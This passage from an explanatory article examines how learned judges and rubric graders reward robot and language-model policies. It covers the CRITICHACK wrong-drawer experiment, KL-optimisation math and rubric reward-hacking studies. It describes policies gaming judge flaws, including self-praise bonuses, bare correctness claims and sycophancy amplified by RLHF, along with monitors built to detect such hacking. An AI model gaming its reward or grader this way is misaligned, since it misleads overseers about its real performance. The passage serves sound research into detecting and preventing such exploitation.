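Guessing would give 0.5, so the weakest judge was barely better than chance on tool use. Some of the errors may come from adding up the frame scores, which can favour an unfinished attempt, as with the half-open drawer. But the judges also missed serious faults in individual frames. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges still gave high rewards. In another, the robot spilled nuts around a plate while pouring them, but GVL's and ReWiND's scores kept rising.

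Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in robot datasets, which researchers collect for policies to imitate. To test this explanation, they gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without retraining the model, in three versions:

1. A written summary of common failures at the task, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' comments.
2. The summary together with pictures from real failed attempts.
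3. The summary, the pictures and a score for every moment of a failed attempt.

Nobody had written scores for each moment, so the researchers used GVL's own. They had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

The written summaries made little difference. Adding pictures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, only the version with scores helped, by about 10%. When the robot dropped a wiper in one video, GVL sharply lowered the score at that moment only if it had the third kind of example.

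An inspector can add "penalise spills" to a judge's prompt in a few seconds, but these results suggest that the instruction may do very little to fix the judge. The other examples did bring an improvement, but they came from the same tasks that the researchers tested, so the results don't show that examples of spilled nuts would help a judge notice spilled coffee. A set of scores can also put two attempts in the right order while being wrong about most of the individual moments.

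One objection is that the judges need more sensors, not better examples, because video doesn't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that the human evaluators recognised these failures without such measurements. That is a good answer for spilled nuts and toppled bowls, but a weaker one for the simulated care tasks, where human raters watching video also gave scores that were too high. Better examples can teach a judge to notice what the camera shows, but detecting some faults requires another sensor.

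### Changing only the words

A formula gives the same answer however an operator describes the task. A model judge receives a written instruction, so an inspector also has to check whether the wording changes the score. The inspector can keep the video fixed, rewrite the instruction without changing its meaning, and compare the scores. For our cup robot, "put the cup on the shelf" could become "place the mug on the shelf" or "the cup should end up on the shelf".

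Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested judges on 2,390 real robot attempts, with about nine paraphrases for each (21,673 in total). They verified the paraphrases, which varied the vocabulary or sentence structure, or switched between describing an action and describing its goal. Rewording alone could change a judge's verdict on the same video from failure to success.

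The problem affected both proprietary and open models, and it grew as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither were models that reasoned explicitly before answering. Reward models trained on labelled robot attempts were much more stable. Models that judge text have a similar weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) tests text reward models on transformed inputs and reports that training them for consistency made them more robust.

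Paraphrase testing is practical because the inspector doesn't need to know the right score. If a judge gives the same video a 2 under one wording and a 5 under another, at least one score is wrong. Anyone with a few videos and access to the judge can run this check, even for a task that no benchmark covers.

But a judge could pass by ignoring the instruction. Liu and colleagues ran the opposite test, in which they kept a successful video fixed and changed the object, action, location or constraint in the instruction, so that the robot's behaviour no longer satisfied it. The judge should then report less progress.

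The larger preview version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave exactly the same progress estimate for the original and the altered instruction in 64–73% of comparisons, depending on what had changed, yet it scored successes above failures 86% of the time. It receives both a demonstration of the task and the instruction, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies mainly on the demonstration. A judge like this could look very stable when the instruction is paraphrased, but it would also keep rewarding the old task after someone changed the instruction.

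Flora did best on this test, reporting more progress for the true instruction than for any of the four altered ones in 70% of attempts, compared with 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst when the altered instruction named a different object. An inspector needs both tests, because a good judge should respond to changes in an instruction's meaning but not to changes in wording alone.

### What passing a test supports

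If a judge gives full marks to a product in the wrong basket, that one test proves it has a fault. Correct answers can't prove that a judge has no faults, however many it gives, because tests cover only the videos that somebody chose. With CARLA's driving reward, by contrast, an inspector can read the largest possible damage penalty from the formula, and that limit holds for any crash on any road.

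The samples can also be small. Flora-Rewarder's 3% rate of false credit is one attempt out of 34, which gives a 95% confidence interval from nearly 0 to about 15%. The interval applies only to failures like those in the benchmark. Training also tends to push a policy towards any fault in the judge that the test missed. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend first testing a judge on choosing between candidates and rejecting known bad behaviour, and using it to train a policy only at the end.

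Results from different tests can also seem to contradict each other. RoboReward was excellent at filtering attempts in RRM-Bench-1K. But in Navasardyan and colleagues' test, a larger version got a balanced accuracy of only 0.62, and Liu and colleagues found that the smaller version scored a success above a failure just 28% of the time. Liu and colleagues counted every tie as an error, and a judge with only five grades produces many ties, so the 28% doesn't show that the judge is worse than guessing. Before relying on a published score, an inspector has to find out how the testers handled ties, which videos they used, and what decision the score is meant to support.

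Repeated testing is probably the best way to find out what an edit to a judge would change. Liang and colleagues' toolbox, RRM-Hub, runs 14 existing reward models through a common interface. It records the exact code version and keeps the original outputs. An inspector who changes a prompt can rerun the same videos and see which verdicts changed. This is slower than changing a weight in a formula and recalculating, and it reveals only changes that appear in the chosen videos' verdicts.

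The correct answers in RRM-Bench-1K come from a method very similar to an explicit reward. For each task, Liang and colleagues listed conditions, such as which object has to end up where, and a rule for when each condition loses its credit. Annotators marked the moments in the videos when something changed, partly by checking suggestions from models. A program then applied the rules to calculate the score at every moment. In the video of the falling bookshelf, both completed steps lose their credit, so the score ends at 0. Adding up the completed actions would have given a final score of 0.25.

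Anyone who disagrees with one of these reference scores can trace it to a particular condition and a time in the video, which they can't do with scores from the judges under test. But people have to write conditions for every task and review every video, which is much of the work that model judges are supposed to save. This also means nobody can use the reference scores to reward a robot while it is learning.

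The rules also have the usual weakness of explicit rewards, since they ignore anything nobody listed. If a task has no condition for gentle handling, a rough attempt gets full credit, and a judge that objected to the roughness would be scored as wrong on the benchmark. Tian and colleagues' human evaluators could penalise roughness without anyone having listed it, but an inspector who disputes one of their scores has at most a short written comment to check it against.

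## A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Tests on recorded videos can't show what happens when a policy trains against a judge, because training changes the attempts that the judge scores. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured that change in *CRITICHACK*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a model judge's scores as the reward. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the drawer above more often, by about the same amount.

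Before trusting a judge, engineers commonly check that it scores successes above failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Both checks passed in this experiment.

### How Robometer learns from comparisons

The judge was Robometer, a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ROBOMETER* to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Elapsed time is a poor label for progress when a robot picks up a cup, drops it and tries again. But it is still easy to tell that a successful attempt was better than that one, so Robometer also learns from comparisons between attempts. Its training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failures.

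During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts which video does the task better, how much progress each frame of the first video shows, and how likely it is that the task is complete at each of those frames. The pairs come from three sources:

1. Two attempts at the same task, one better than the other.
2. Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The other video counts as worse, and its correct progress is 0.
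3. A successful video, and a version of it in which the robot's progress runs backwards.

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each attempt separately, whereas Robometer compares two attempts by processing both videos together. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.33 for a Bradley-Terry version and 0.31 for a version trained only on progress labels.

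Robometer, used as a reward, raised a policy's success rate on one real-robot task from 20% to 85%. The policy reached 55% with RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give full marks for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the robot was told to put an onion in a pot but put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The smaller RoboReward model gave this attempt a 4 and the larger one a 5.

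The second source of training pairs may not fully protect Robometer from this mistake, because two tasks picked at random usually differ in much more than the object. Half of these pairs come from the same dataset, so that the model can't rely on the background, but probably few of them show the same action on two neighbouring objects. Liang and colleagues' survey notes that a judge of outcomes can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. To reject a wrong object, it needs examples of that error or a reliable link between the instruction's words and the objects in the picture.

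### Ten points more success, eleven points more failure

In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. The robot succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the robot doesn't succeed and the upper drawer ends up more than 20 mm further open than it started. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator, while Robometer received only images and the instruction.

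The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a model judge's scores. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward. Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward was explicit and had one feature, the middle drawer's opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

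The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points. The Robometer and control figures are averages over five runs, and the others over three.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (larger model) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Control: middle drawer's opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

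Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 in any control run. The average difference was 9.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it must have caused the extra failures.

The rise in success is also less impressive than it looks, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, 5.1 of which came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer. In the control runs, such attempts accounted for 3.7 points of a 14.5-point rise. The control formula has no term for the upper drawer, so an inspector can see in advance that it won't discourage the robot from opening that drawer.

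The third row of the table has a further problem. Robometer's published recipe subtracts a point for every step, adds back up to a point for progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, so an attempt that ends early loses fewer points. An inspector could see the penalty per step by reading the formula, but not that the success test is faulty. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the test ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. It also ended the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes.

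Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of the next table covers 120 attempts.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the control reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap of 14.2 points between Robometer and the control has a wide confidence interval, from 4.2 to 25.0. But each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

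### Why both checks passed

The robot never completed the nut-and-peg task that Gumbsch and colleagues studied, so measuring its success rate would have exposed the faulty judge. The drawer robot's success rate rose, however, and a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that misses every handle from one that opens the wrong drawer.

The other check measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. A common metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which would normally be reassuring.

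That figure combines two very different results. The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated the successes from the other failures very well (0.914), but barely separated them from the wrong-object failures (0.539). The overall figure is the average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

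AUROC = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures make up only 17% of the weight in the overall figure, so even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, that figure would still have been about 0.76 (0.83 × 0.914).

Something similar happened in a second set of experiments, which used a different drawer layout and a policy already trained on model judges' scores. Across 20,992 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but only 0.372 for telling successes from wrong-object failures, so it usually scored opening the wrong drawer higher than opening the right one. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

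To test whether Robometer was using the word "middle", Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with other instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). When it was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to almost zero. Robometer's scores reflected whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not which drawer it named. The larger RoboReward model made the same mistake. Under the control formula, an attempt that leaves the middle drawer closed gets exactly 0, whatever happens to the other drawers.

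### Which outcomes training makes more common

These scores explain why the checks missed the problem, but not why training made it worse. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 it gave successes, so a robot maximizing its score should have opened the middle drawer.

The explanation depends on where the policy starts. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the policy maximises

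average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the starting policy and π is the new one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π0(τ)) over the trajectories τ that π produces. It is 0 when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. A large β keeps π close to π0, which is called weak optimisation.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy

π*(τ) = π0(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where r(τ) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β·log(π*(τ)/π0(τ)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms in π0 cancel and leave

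β·log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second part is highest when the KL divergence is 0, so the best policy is π*. Training multiplies the probability of every trajectory by exp(r/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.5, a trajectory that scores 1 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.

The same reasoning applies to a group of attempts with the same outcome:

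new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) in the group) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and this simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (group's mean reward − overall mean reward)/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts, even if success scores higher.

In the drawer task the overall mean was only 0.32, because more than two thirds of the attempts were failures that scored about 0.18 on average. With β = 2, for example, the formula gives:

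| Outcome | Mean score | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Training replaces poor attempts with both kinds of high-scoring attempt, successes and wrong-object failures. In the second set of experiments, Luo and colleagues compared what the robot did before and after training from the same random seeds. Of the attempts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

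They also reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts with the exact formula, choosing β so that the mean reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. The prediction for wrong-object failures was too low, perhaps because training can create new behaviour, while reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs. The formula is also an approximation for the main experiments, which limited the size of each update instead of using the exact penalty it assumes.

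Nothing in the derivation is specific to robots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to explain why language models can become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. They also give an exact expression for the change in how often a behaviour occurs:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

Here p is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour, and m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/β) with and without it. If p is 0, the formula predicts no change, so it can't predict a trick that first appears during training.

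Under strong optimisation (a small β), a few very high scores can dominate these averages, making the mean reward an unreliable guide. Luo and colleagues observed this in a restricted version of the drawer task, in which the policy could only choose between 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to somewhat different behaviour. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would at least have alerted the engineers.

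### Accurate rewards can still train bad policies

The drawer result is one case of a general problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which Luo and colleagues cite, shows that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy's true return falls short of the best possible return.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed. A reward model correctly gives 1 to every success and 0 to 799 of the failures, but gives 2 to the remaining failure. Its average error is 0.002, and its AUROC is above 0.998. The formula for π* gives these results:

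| Strength of optimisation | Success | Overrated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 63% | 2.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

This reward model is very useful at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 its single error dominates the policy almost completely. Nobody could predict which would happen from the error rate alone. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for judging a reward model by the value of the policy it produces, and not only by its error on the original data.

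Accuracy can mislead in the other direction too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when the model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to do, so that the policy has little to learn from. They measure the spread of these scores by their variance, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

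variance^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is 10 times higher. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that is good for one policy can be bad for another. The proofs and experiments concern language models, and some of the proofs cover only a simplified kind of policy. Still, they give a reason to doubt any ranking of judges that leaves out the policy.

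### Swapping two cubes

A second task shows how much can depend on the policy and the scene. A simulated robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or a similar red. The starting policy's choice of cube depended mostly on position and little on colour. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position.

Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements before training on any of them. Because the policy was in effect choosing between two positions, they compared the mean score of wrong stacks with the mean score of correct stacks, rather than with the mean for all attempts.

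| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, similar red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20%, then 69% |
| Target second, similar red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18%, then 0% |
| Target first, either decoy second | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 18%, then 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The first two rows have the same judge, starting policy and cubes, and only the positions differ. In one arrangement Robometer trained the robot to stack the wrong cube most of the time, and in the other it removed the error completely, so a single accuracy figure for Robometer could not describe both results.

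The table also shows a weakness in the method. The arithmetic is simple, but an inspector has to understand the policy before doing it. The mean score for all attempts was between 0.30 and 0.34 in each arrangement, and wrong stacks were above it every time. An inspector who used the drawer rule would therefore have predicted more wrong stacks in all three arrangements and been wrong in two. Luo and colleagues had to work out how the policy picked a cube before they could choose the right comparison, and they did this by studying 185 stacks it had made with the cubes in both orders.

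### Four steps before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that an inspector can make before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with. In the drawer task these are all attempts, and in the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

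The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The researchers tried it in nine studies and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of those predictions before training. The check also works on real video, where Robometer's mean score before training was 0.59 for the robot's wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. But only 8.3% of attempts failed this way, so the 0.59 is an average over just ten attempts, and checking for a rarer failure would take many more.

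The check predicts whether an error will become more common, but not by how much. For the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored above the mean by 0.29 with Robometer, 0.16 with RoboReward and 0.07 with Robometer's published recipe. These scales aren't directly comparable, but all three rewards raised wrong-object failures to between 9 and 10 points above the control.

The evidence covers two tasks, which the researchers designed so that the robot could easily choose the wrong object. The policies were small ones trained for a single task, not general-purpose robot models, and some rewards had only three training runs. The real robot attempted only the drawer task. The starting policies failed most of the time, so the mean score was low and a wrong-object failure could easily score above it. As a policy improves, its mean score rises, so an inspector should repeat the comparison during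 training with fresh attempts.

The second step is the most demanding, because someone first has to decide which failures to look for. In simulation, the label comes from an explicit formula over named features, in this case how far each drawer has moved. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos and apply a similar rule. If nobody thinks of the upper drawer, its failures stay mixed in with the others, and the check can't detect them.

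### Putting the other drawers back

If the check fails, gentler training only delays the problem. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. It also didn't help to score each video under both instructions and subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes 81% of the time.

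A repair that did work, called re-rendering, changes the pictures without changing the judge. After each attempt, the software takes the simulator's record of the eight moments that Robometer scores, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position, and redraws the pictures for Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures show the robot arm, a closed middle drawer, and the upper drawer where it started.

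On the starting policy's attempts, this reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61). Training then gave the results expected from the check. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9, much like the control. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained with re-rendering opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. Re-rendering without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

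A simpler rule gives no reward whenever an unnamed object moves by more than 1 mm. In the drawer task, this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The reason is easy to find before training. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule gave them no reward.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise success, using 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. In the second set of drawer experiments, using the classifier alone as the reward increased success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added little to the trained classifier.

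Re-rendering needs no such labels, but it needs the position of every object and a list of the objects the instruction names. Anyone with that information could also write the control formula, which worked equally well. The practical advantage of re-rendering is that the same procedure can serve many tasks, including ones where success is hard to write as a formula. It is difficult to use on a real robot because nobody can reset a real scene in the middle of a recorded attempt. The robot policies in this study were trained entirely in simulation, which avoided that problem.

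The description of the procedure also lets an inspector work out part of what the reward ignores. The software puts unnamed objects back before Robometer scores the pictures, so nothing that happens to those objects can lower the score directly. If a robot opens the right drawer but knocks a vase off the cabinet, the pictures will show the vase still in place. Knowing this, the inspector can add a separate penalty for broken vases.

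## Language-model judges that train software agents

Software agents have gone through the same change as robots. These agents are language models that complete tasks by writing code, editing files and operating other programs. Early training often took its reward from a rule-based checker that ran unit tests or compared a final answer with the correct one, and anyone could read the checker's code. Many tasks have no such check. Tasks in BankerToolBench, for example, take a junior investment banker about five hours and include building a valuation in a spreadsheet.

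For tasks like these, a model usually grades the agent's work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 of the BankerToolBench tasks, whose rubrics each have 67 to 128 criteria. A rubric looks much more like an explicit reward than a preference judge does, because its criteria have names and weights. But it has no formula for deciding whether the work meets a criterion.

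### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. The judge gives a verdict g, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't:

R = (sum of w·g over desirable criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable ones) / (sum of all |w|)

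Suppose an agent has to fix a crash in a program, and the judge grades its work against this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash no longer happens | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| A new test covers the crash | 3 | No | 0 |
| The summary explains the cause | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The agent changed unrelated files | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 11/14, or 0.79. A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

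An inspector can see that the missing test lowered the score by 3 points, and can recalculate every stored score after changing a weight. Neither is possible with a preference judge. But if the judge wrongly decides that a test covers the crash, the reward becomes 1, and the table does not show the mistake.

### One rubric, several readings

Two models can apply the same rubric differently. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each applied 931 criteria to the work of three AI research systems and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini counted the criterion as met and Claude didn't. The choice of judge is therefore part of the objective, even though it isn't written in the rubric.

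The evidence available to the judge matters too. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers independently check each of 2,464 criteria. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The researchers compared four automated graders with these labels and with similar labels for personal tasks such as managing a calendar.

| Grader | How it examines the work | Errors, banking | Errors, personal tasks |
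|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Chooses which files to open and which checks to run | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Reads the record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Inspects files in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Gandalf's error rate on the banking tasks is close to the rate at which two bankers disagreed, so the best graders are useful. But Archipelago's errors doubled on the personal tasks, where the grader must often check whether the agent sent a message or created an event, which extracted text may not show. The graders also differ in other ways, so access to evidence may not explain the whole gap.

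Ambiguous words leave a further choice to the judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites an OpenAI rubric for political bias that uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions differ on what counts as legitimate, and a judge has to choose one meaning to give a score. Human judges face the same problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models graded a Thai bar-exam answer. They agreed on which citation was missing but not on the grade band for such an answer. One examiner read the rules strictly, two read them generously, and the models fell in between. The written regulation allowed both the strict and the generous reading.

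In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite for clarity the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a test of text summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more but came no closer to human annotators.

One possible reason is that human raters use conventions that the rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that model judges read the criteria literally, whereas people grading essays by language learners compare them with other learners' essays. Its data can't separate this explanation from others, such as a reluctance to give top grades. Whatever the reason, an inspector shouldn't take agreement among several models as proof that they read the rubric correctly.

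### What training does with generous verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, with another model, the training judge, grading each answer against a rubric. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

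With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy before training gave little sign of this. It matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and only about 10 verdicts in 100 were false credits. But if a judge credits only 30 criteria in 100, 10 false credits make up a third of everything it rewards. Overall accuracy also counts the criteria the judge correctly rejected, so it makes the problem look smaller.

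The errors also show that judges do not reliably follow written instructions. The grading prompt allowed credit for a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Yet in 32.9% of the 53,447 false credits that the researchers classified, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

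A stronger judge doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

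The rubrics' weighting is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight is for including something in the answer, and less than 9% depends on checking that the content is true or that something undesirable is absent. An inspector can find this imbalance by adding up the weights. However, the researchers did not test whether changing the balance would fix the problem, and no human graded these comparisons.

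*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of attempts on a random selection of the criteria, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed with one fixed template. This may make policies exploit the existing criteria less, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

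### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

In a judge's score, noise is random error, while bias is a consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as self-praise in an answer. Reward hacking here means training in which the part of the score due to bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

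Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every answer that praises itself, and its random errors are typically about 0.3. Nobody could detect the bias from a single score. Over 1,000 such answers, the average random error shrinks to about 0.01, but the bias stays at 0.1. Training uses many thousands of answers, so even a small bias can steer it.

An inspector with only the score can't separate the three parts. Wang and colleagues therefore built an environment with a bias they controlled. One judge graded each answer normally, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The policy received only the total. The researchers tested each of four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format) on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations.

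The table shows the training step at which it began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
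| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |

On both sets of tasks, hacking began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on true quality makes such a feature more frequent, and the policy then finds the bonus. There were only three runs on each set of tasks, but chance would produce this order in both sets only once in 36 times.

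Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without an added bias raised it to 47.4.

The researchers also built a detection agent, a language model with analysis tools that searches the training records for the start of reward hacking. It received the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors, which examined answers one step at a time, each missed hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, these results don't measure false alarms. They do show that complete records of the answers can help an inspector locate the start of hacking, even without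 a breakdown of the score.

### Predicting the first flaw that a policy exploits

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature in the two combinations without hacking. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this idea into an audit that an inspector can do before training. They studied judges that check answers to maths problems against the correct answer. These judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be right.

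A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Multiplying this by 256, the number of answers in each of their training steps, gives the expected number of rewarded answers per step. Here is an invented example with three patterns:

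| Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
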